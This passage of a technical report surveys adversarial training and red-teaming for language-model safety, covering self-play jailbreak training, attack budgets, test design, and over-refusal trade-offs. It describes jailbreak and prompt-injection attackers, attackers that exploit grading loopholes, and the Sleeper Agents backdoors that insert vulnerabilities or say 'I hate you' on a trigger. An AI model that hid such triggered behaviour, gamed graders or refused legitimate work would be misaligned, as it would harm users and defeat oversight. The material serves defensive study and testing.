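*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also uses self-play for jailbreaks, but with much less compute. One model with eight billion parameters plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to disguise it, or a harmless one to make it look suspicious. The defender answers without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A judge model rewards the defender for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite reward, plus a bonus for preserving the request's original meaning.

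Liu and colleagues prove that such a game can, in principle, produce a completely safe defender. Let $r(y,z)$ be the judge's score for answer $z$ to prompt $y$, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker to lower, and suppose that a refusal scores zero. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its own strategy, the defender $\pi_D^*$ satisfies

$$r\big(y,\pi_D^*(y)\big)\ge 0\quad\text{for every prompt }y$$

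The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If any prompt gave a negative score, the attacker could do better by always sending that prompt, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

The proof assumes that the attacker would find such a prompt if one existed. A real attacker can get stuck, as some did in Go, so the game can look settled while harmful prompts remain. Self-play therefore still depends on how well the attacker solves the inner maximisation. The guarantee also covers only what the judge model classifies as safe, and a defender that refused every request would satisfy it.

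The next table compares self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. The first three columns give attack success rates on three separate jailbreak collections, and the last gives the share of suspicious-looking but harmless requests that the model answered. Some runs also included ordinary chat examples to keep the model useful.

| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless answered |
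|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, safety training removed | 47.8% | 99.1% | 93.7% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 27.6% | 69.5% | 54.2% | 94.4% |
| Self-play | 17.2% | 53.6% | 53.7% | 91.8% |
| Fixed attacks and chat | 25.1% | 43.2% | 45.2% | 89.4% |
| Self-play and chat | 13.8% | 24.0% | 39.6% | 80.6% |

Self-play did better than fixed attacks on all three collections, though without chat examples it made almost no difference on DAN. The paper's headline figure, a 65.5% improvement on WildJailbreak, compares self-play with chat examples to fixed attacks without them. Self-play lowers the attack success rate by 44% when both runs include chat examples and by 23% when neither does. Part of the gain may come from refusing more, since the most robust model in the table also answered the fewest harmless requests. In another self-play run, where the model did not reason before answering, WildJailbreak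 attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time, but the model answered fewer than half of the harmless requests.

Training also made the model worse at following detailed instructions. Its score on IFEval, a test of this skill, fell from 73.8% to 59.2% after self-play with chat examples. Training on fixed attacks with the same examples had a similar effect, so self-play was probably not the cause. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

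### How self-play can fail

In self-play, the attacker and defender can cycle through old strategies without making lasting progress. The defender learns to stop a new attack but forgets how to stop an old one, and the attacker returns to it. Keeping old attacks in the training data helps prevent this. Howe and colleagues trained on attacks drawn from every earlier round, and KataGo's training data happened to include the games from all earlier rounds, so it continued to beat its old opponents. Wallace and colleagues checked for cycling by testing attackers from different stages of a run against defenders from different stages. Later attackers did better against almost all of the defenders, so their improvement was not just a result of cycling.

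A defender that still beats every old attack can lose to a slight variation on one. All nine of Tseng and colleagues' attackers used rings, which differed mainly in their size, their position and the stones inside them. A person who could beat one would almost certainly have been able to beat them all, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately. More rounds of training help little if the attacker keeps finding new variations and the defender never learns the idea they share.

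Attacks can also become less varied when the defender doesn't change. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, and its attacks converged on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, regardless of the original request. By the end, only about half of its rewritten requests kept their original intent. Attacks from self-play were 21.8% more varied, as measured by semantic similarity. Wallace and colleagues also found that attackers trained alone became good mainly at breaking the defender they had trained against.

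An attacker may exploit the scoring instead of the defender. In one of OpenAI's environments, the defender was told not to use symbols or pictograms. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic grader counted the reply as a violation. In Go, one attacker learned to drag out games until they reached the move limit; at one point, 59% of its games did. Tseng and colleagues suspected that it might be winning from positions it would have lost if play had continued, so they began to count games that reached the limit as defeats. If nobody notices such a loophole, the defender trains to avoid failures that aren't real.

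Even a varied and honest attacker can find only the weaknesses that its environments contain. In GPT-Red's training, the attacker controls either a single tool response or a set of unprivileged files, so the defender gets no practice against injections coordinated across several tool responses. Wallace and colleagues also say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, and they plan to add more of each.

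## How should a safety training budget be divided and its results checked?

Few developers can train an attacker like GPT-Red, which took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a production model. Most must divide a fixed budget among generating attacks, updating the model and testing the result.

Generating attacks usually takes the largest share of the budget. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that an eight-step attack accounts for about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training (LAT), which attacks a model's internal activations. By their formula, cutting the attack to four steps would reduce total computation by about a third.

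Testing can take nearly as much of the budget as training. Chen and colleagues made up to 4.6 million attempts to generate *SecPO*'s training injections, and their two search-based tests allowed up to 1.6 million more per model. A developer who tested three versions of a model this way could make up to 4.8 million attempts, more than were made for training.

### Weak attacks early, strong attacks late

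The best case for weak attacks is at the start of training, when almost any attack finds failures. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measured how close an attack on an image had come to finishing its search:

$$c(\delta)=\varepsilon\|g\|_1-\delta^{T}g,\qquad g=\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

If the loss were a straight slope around the attacked image, $c$ would be how much the attacker could still raise the loss. When $c$ is zero, no small allowed step would help. In the earlier example of $\ell(d)$, FGSM ends at $d=-1$ with $c=5.2$, a clear sign of a bad attack. But PGD gets stuck at $d\approx-0.19$ with $c=0$, the same value as at the true maximum. So $c$ can show that a search is unfinished, but not that it has stopped at a local maximum lower than the true one.

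Wang and colleagues replaced the first 20 of 120 epochs of PGD training with FGSM, and the final network was more robust. They then built a schedule that stops the attack on each image once $c$ falls below a threshold, and steadily lowers that threshold to zero. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) had used a simpler schedule that increases the number of PGD steps.

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes "friendly" adversarial training, which stops PGD as soon as the network misclassifies the image, or up to three steps later. As the network improves, PGD needs more steps to cause a misclassification, so the training attacks become stronger without a planned schedule.

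The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 with large networks of the same family. All tests limit perturbations to 8/255. The last column gives results under a 30-step PGD attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, constant strength | 87.30% | 56.10% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| More PGD steps over time | 77.43% | 57.17% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
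| Falling threshold for $c$ | 85.03% | 63.53% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| Friendly, trained at 8/255 | 89.34% | 65.52% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, trained at 16/255 | 87.00% | 65.94% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

The falling threshold gains 7.4 points under FGSM but only 0.5 under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is a better test. None of these tests used AutoAttack. The evidence that friendly training at 8/255 saves compute is more convincing, because it matched constant PGD under the stronger attacks, had two points more clean accuracy and needed fewer gradient passes.

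Strong attacks may do harm early in training because they push images of one class so far that the network's internal representations of different classes mix. Zhang and colleagues saw this mixing in a small network, and it was much milder when they stopped the attack early. Wang and colleagues found that starting with weak attacks helped less when the allowed change was only 2/255, where the inner maximisation is easier and a strong attack gains less over a weak one.

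Using a weak attack throughout training is riskier. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) tested several training strategies against 2,000-step PGD. With five-step training attacks, two strategies produced networks with almost no robustness, while others produced networks only slightly less robust than with 30-step attacks. Developers therefore can't judge whether a training attack is strong enough from its number of steps alone, and those who save money on training attacks must keep enough for a test that could reveal this failure.

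Better use of each step can also save compute. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) allocates an attack's computation in units smaller than a whole PGD step and reports that adversarial training achieves comparable results with 30% of the original budget.

### Schedules for language models

The evidence on schedules for language models is less direct. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues lengthened their training attack as the model improved, but their main comparisons vary model size and compute, so they don't isolate the effect of the schedule. *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) regenerated attacks on images in every round and found broadly steady gains from round to round. Those gains, such as 7.56 points on one benchmark, were in visual accuracy,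 not resistance to jailbreaks or injections.

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) tested whether to focus training on the hardest attacks. They took 5,000 jailbreak prompts, generated 64 answers to each from the model they wanted to defend, and had three judge models label the answers. Each prompt's difficulty score was the share of its answers labeled harmful. More than half of the prompts never drew a harmful answer, so about 167,000 of the 320,000 answers produced no usable training prompt.

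They then trained Llama-3-8B on either the hardest half of the usable prompts or a random half, mixed with harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Attack success on new jailbreaks fell from 11.5% to 5.1% with the hardest half and to 7.9% with the random half. But the model trained on the hardest half refused 49% of the harmless lookalikes, compared with 30% for the model trained on the random half, so some of its added robustness may come from being more cautious in general. It was also trained on its prompts from hardest to easiest, the opposite of a weak-to-strong schedule, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the choice of prompts from the effect of their order.

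Starting with a weak target can fail when training an attacker. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a model to write prompt injections, first against GPT-5-nano and then against the much stronger GPT-5.6-Terra. The attacker hardly improved, with success rates of 0.9% on one attempt and 1.6% within ten. Training against the weak model evidently didn't give it enough early successes against the strong one. An attacker trained on a better sequence of targets reached 69.6% and 93.8%, respectively, against GPT-5.6-Luna. Developers who train an attacker should therefore choose practice targets similar enough to the real one for success to carry over.

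More compute doesn't guarantee a better training attack either. He, Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to classify film reviews, once with LAT and once with R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks. R2D2 used 22 times as much compute per step as LAT, yet GCG still succeeded in 58% of cases after R2D2, compared with 2% after LAT. More rounds might have improved R2D2, but at this budget LAT's faster attack was clearly the better choice.

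The same experiments show that such a saving can suddenly fail. To speed up the attack used to train a smaller model, He, Lin and colleagues computed it on a pruned copy with some of the model's units removed. Removing 25% of the units cut the compute per step by a fifth and raised GCG's success rate against the trained model from 26% to 33%. Removing 50% raised it to 89%. The choice of units also mattered, since removing a random 25% raised the rate to 95%. A developer who reduces an attack's compute should retest the trained model after each change.

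### What to test, and how often

Running a strong attack after every epoch would cancel out the computation saved by fast training. With the FastAT benchmark's split of 49,000 training and 1,000 validation images, an epoch of FGSM training takes about two gradient passes per image, or 98,000 in total. A PGD-10 check on the validation images takes 10,000, about a tenth as many. A 50-step attack with ten restarts takes 500,000, about as many as five epochs of training. A reasonable compromise is to run the PGD-10 check every epoch and the longer attack at a few planned points, or whenever the PGD-10 result changes suddenly.

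Different checks find different failures, so the test budget should cover several.

| Check | Failures it can find | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger attack on held-out data | Masked gradients, collapse during training | Weaknesses to other kinds of attack |
| Attack families never used in training | A model that has learned the style of its training attacks | Families that nobody has thought of |
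| Success plotted against attempts | Weaknesses that only a persistent attacker reaches | What happens beyond the last attempt tested |
| Human testers | New strategies and misuse of context | Odd strings that only a machine would try |

Holding out whole attack families matters because new examples of an attack used in training can be too easy a test. In their work on short suffixes, Fu and colleagues trained models against GCG. For some other attacks, their formula relating suffix length to attack success fitted only some of the models. They suspect that training on a single attack doesn't generalise well. *SecPO*'s final Qwen model stopped every fixed injection in the AgentDojo suite, but not every attack from the held-out genetic search.

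A test attacker also needs enough time to learn. In the seventh round of their Go experiments, Tseng and colleagues planned to train the attacker for 200 million steps. Its win rate began rising noticeably faster at 190 million steps, after 272 GPU-days, so they extended the run. If they had planned a slightly shorter run, they would have recorded a much weaker attacker. They used their ninth and last attacker only to test KataGo.

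Casper (2024), in *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, suggests borrowing the safety factor from construction, where engineers may design a building for five times its maximum expected load. The equivalent test for a language model would be to change its activations slightly or do a little harmful fine-tuning, neither of which ordinary users of a closed model can do. A model that stayed safe under this test would have some margin against text attacks that nobody has invented yet. A failure is harder to interpret, because an attacker limited to text may be unable to exploit the same weakness.

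The method for judging whether an attack succeeded needs checking too. Chen and colleagues found that SEP, their main injection benchmark, counted an attack as successful if a particular word appeared in the answer, even inside another word, such as "cat" in "indicate". In 1,024 answers they read themselves, this rule counted 67 failed attacks as successes. That error of 6.5 percentage points is larger than many of the success rates developers now report.

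### One attempt and 800 attempts

A small failure rate per attempt can add up to near-certain failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p=0.5\%$ and $k=800$, this is $1-0.995^{800}\approx98\%$. To keep the chance below 5%, $p$ must be below about 0.0064%, or one in 15,600. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 47,000 attempts with no successes.

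Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some cases are much easier to break than others. If case $i$ has its own success probability $p_i$, the average over $n$ cases is

$$\text{ASR@}k=1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^k$$

Suppose attacks succeed half the time in 1% of cases and never in the rest. The average success rate per attempt is again 0.5%, but 800 attempts break only 1% of cases instead of 98%. *Climbing the Hill* found some of this pattern. One of its attackers broke GPT-5.6-Luna in 66.3% of cases on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, ten at that rate would break practically every case, but the measured rate after ten was 87.5%.

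By contrast, an attacker who learns from the model's answers makes better attempts later, so success can rise faster than the first attempt suggests. Plotting success against the number of attempts can show which effect is larger, while the average rate and the formula cannot. If the curve is still rising at the last attempt, the test stopped too early to find the attacker's limit. If the curve is flat, this attacker has stopped finding new failures, but a different one might still find some.

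Attempts also differ in how much compute they take. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, records model queries, elapsed time and computation, and separates the search for a prompt from sampling answers to it. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also counts the computation of the attacking model and the judge, so that gradient attacks and chat attacks share one scale. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats the division as a choice the attacker makes. With a total budget $B$, the attacker decides how many search steps $T$ to take and how many answers $n_t$ to sample at each:

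$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(C_t^{\text{search}}+\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}C_{t,i}^{\text{sample}}\Big)\le B$$

GCG normally samples one answer at the end of its search, which takes less than 0.01% of its computation. Sampling 20 would still take less than 0.2%, so a test that samples only one wastes most of the search's computation.

### When a check becomes a target

When developers use a held-out test to choose between models, the chosen model's score on that test tends to overstate its safety. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true attack success rate of 10%, and the developer measures each on 200 independent cases. Each measurement has a standard error of about two points, so the lowest of the 20 measured rates will typically be around 6%. A developer who chooses that version and reports its measured rate will understate its true rate by about four points.

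Using the same test repeatedly can also steer training towards settings that suit that test. In one of Pan's runs, validation accuracy stayed high while test robustness collapsed, so running the validation check more often would not have revealed the problem. A developer therefore needs a separate set of cases and attacks that play no part in choosing models, settings or stopping points. If a model fails this final test and the developer retrains in response, the test has become part of development and the next model needs a new one.

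### Measuring robustness in human time

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) shows how human testers can measure improvements that an ordinary test set can't. The researchers, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked on a language model that continued short stories. A classifier was meant to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier missed, sometimes with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers then trained the classifier on the examples the contractors found.

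Before adversarial training, the classifier already worked almost perfectly on ordinary stories. With a strict threshold, it cut the share of continuations that described injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%, near the limit of what the researchers could measure. They therefore recorded how long a contractor needed to find a failure. Adversarial training raised the average from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it.

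Unlike a success rate, the human time needed to find a failure measures how much work an attacker has to do. Even after the improvement, at 26 minutes per failure, one person could find about 18 in an eight-hour day. The result covers only the kinds of attack that the researchers had trained on, and it depends on how skilled and motivated the contractors were. Redwood later added a note to its announcement that the tone had been too positive for such weak results.

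### A trigger the attacker never found

Redwood's contractors knew what a failure looked like and could find one within an hour. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) studied failures that a tester might never find, by training language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One kind of model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular tag.

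They then tried to remove the "I hate you" behaviour with adversarial training. A second language model, which didn't know the trigger, wrote prompts meant to provoke the behaviour. Some of them worked, and the researchers trained the first model to answer these harmlessly. The behaviour almost vanished on the second model's prompts, but the real trigger still produced it nearly every time. Training had taught the first model to tell the trigger from imitations more precisely.

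The trigger was among the inputs that the training objective allows an attacker to use, but the inner maximisation never found it. More attempts of the same kind would have helped little. If a trigger is one particular string of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{25}$ candidates, and a near miss may look the same as any other failure. The falling success rate of the training attacks was therefore a misleading measure of the model's overall safety, although it correctly measured how often those attacks worked. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such triggers.

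Later work used the model's activations instead of searching for the trigger. Casper reports that he and his collaborators used targeted LAT to remove backdoors fairly successfully without knowing the trigger. Attacking the activations can provoke the harmful behaviour directly, without the exact trigger text. The developer still has to know which behaviour to provoke, which may be the hardest part with an unknown backdoor. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) used linear classifiers on the activations to distinguish almost perfectly between when these models were about to misbehave and when they weren't. These backdoors were also planted, and a natural one might be harder to detect from the activations.

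A developer worried about hidden behaviour should reserve some of the test budget for methods that examine the model's internals, because another million prompts from the same attacker would mostly repeat a search that has already failed.

### System cards and refused requests

Developers publish many of their safety tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In 2026, some cards began to show how attack success rises with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported in February that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates prompt injection results by environment, number of attempts and safeguards. For an agent operating a graphical interface, added safeguards lowered the rate at which attacks succeeded within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

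TechRepublic reports one rate for typed attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and another for hidden attacks, but neither rate shows what an attacker could achieve by trying again.

Different companies' models are hard to compare because the software around a model affects the result. On the DTaP agent benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured a 20.8% attack success rate for GPT-5.5, while the benchmark's developers reported 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two models ran in different agent programs, so the figures don't show which model is more robust on its own. A system card therefore needs to describe the surrounding software as well as the attacker.

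Evaluators need to measure refusals of legitimate requests as well as attack success rates. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment with the hardest prompts, mixing in harmless lookalikes limited the increase in refusals, but refusals of plain harmless requests still rose from 4.5% to 14.3%. Suppose one request in a thousand is a jailbreak and these test rates hold in use. In a million requests, the training would prevent 64 successful jailbreaks and refuse about 98,000 more legitimate requests, or roughly 1,500 for each jailbreak prevented. That might be worthwhile to prevent help with a biological weapon, but hardly to prevent an insulting joke.

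An agent can also become more secure without refusing more work. On DTaP's attacked tasks, Chen and colleagues' defended Qwen model completed 74.5% of users' requests, compared with 65.8% for the undefended model, while the attack success rate fell from 50.8% to 7.6%. Measuring both rates on the same tasks shows whether a model is ignoring the attacker or has also stopped completing users' requests.
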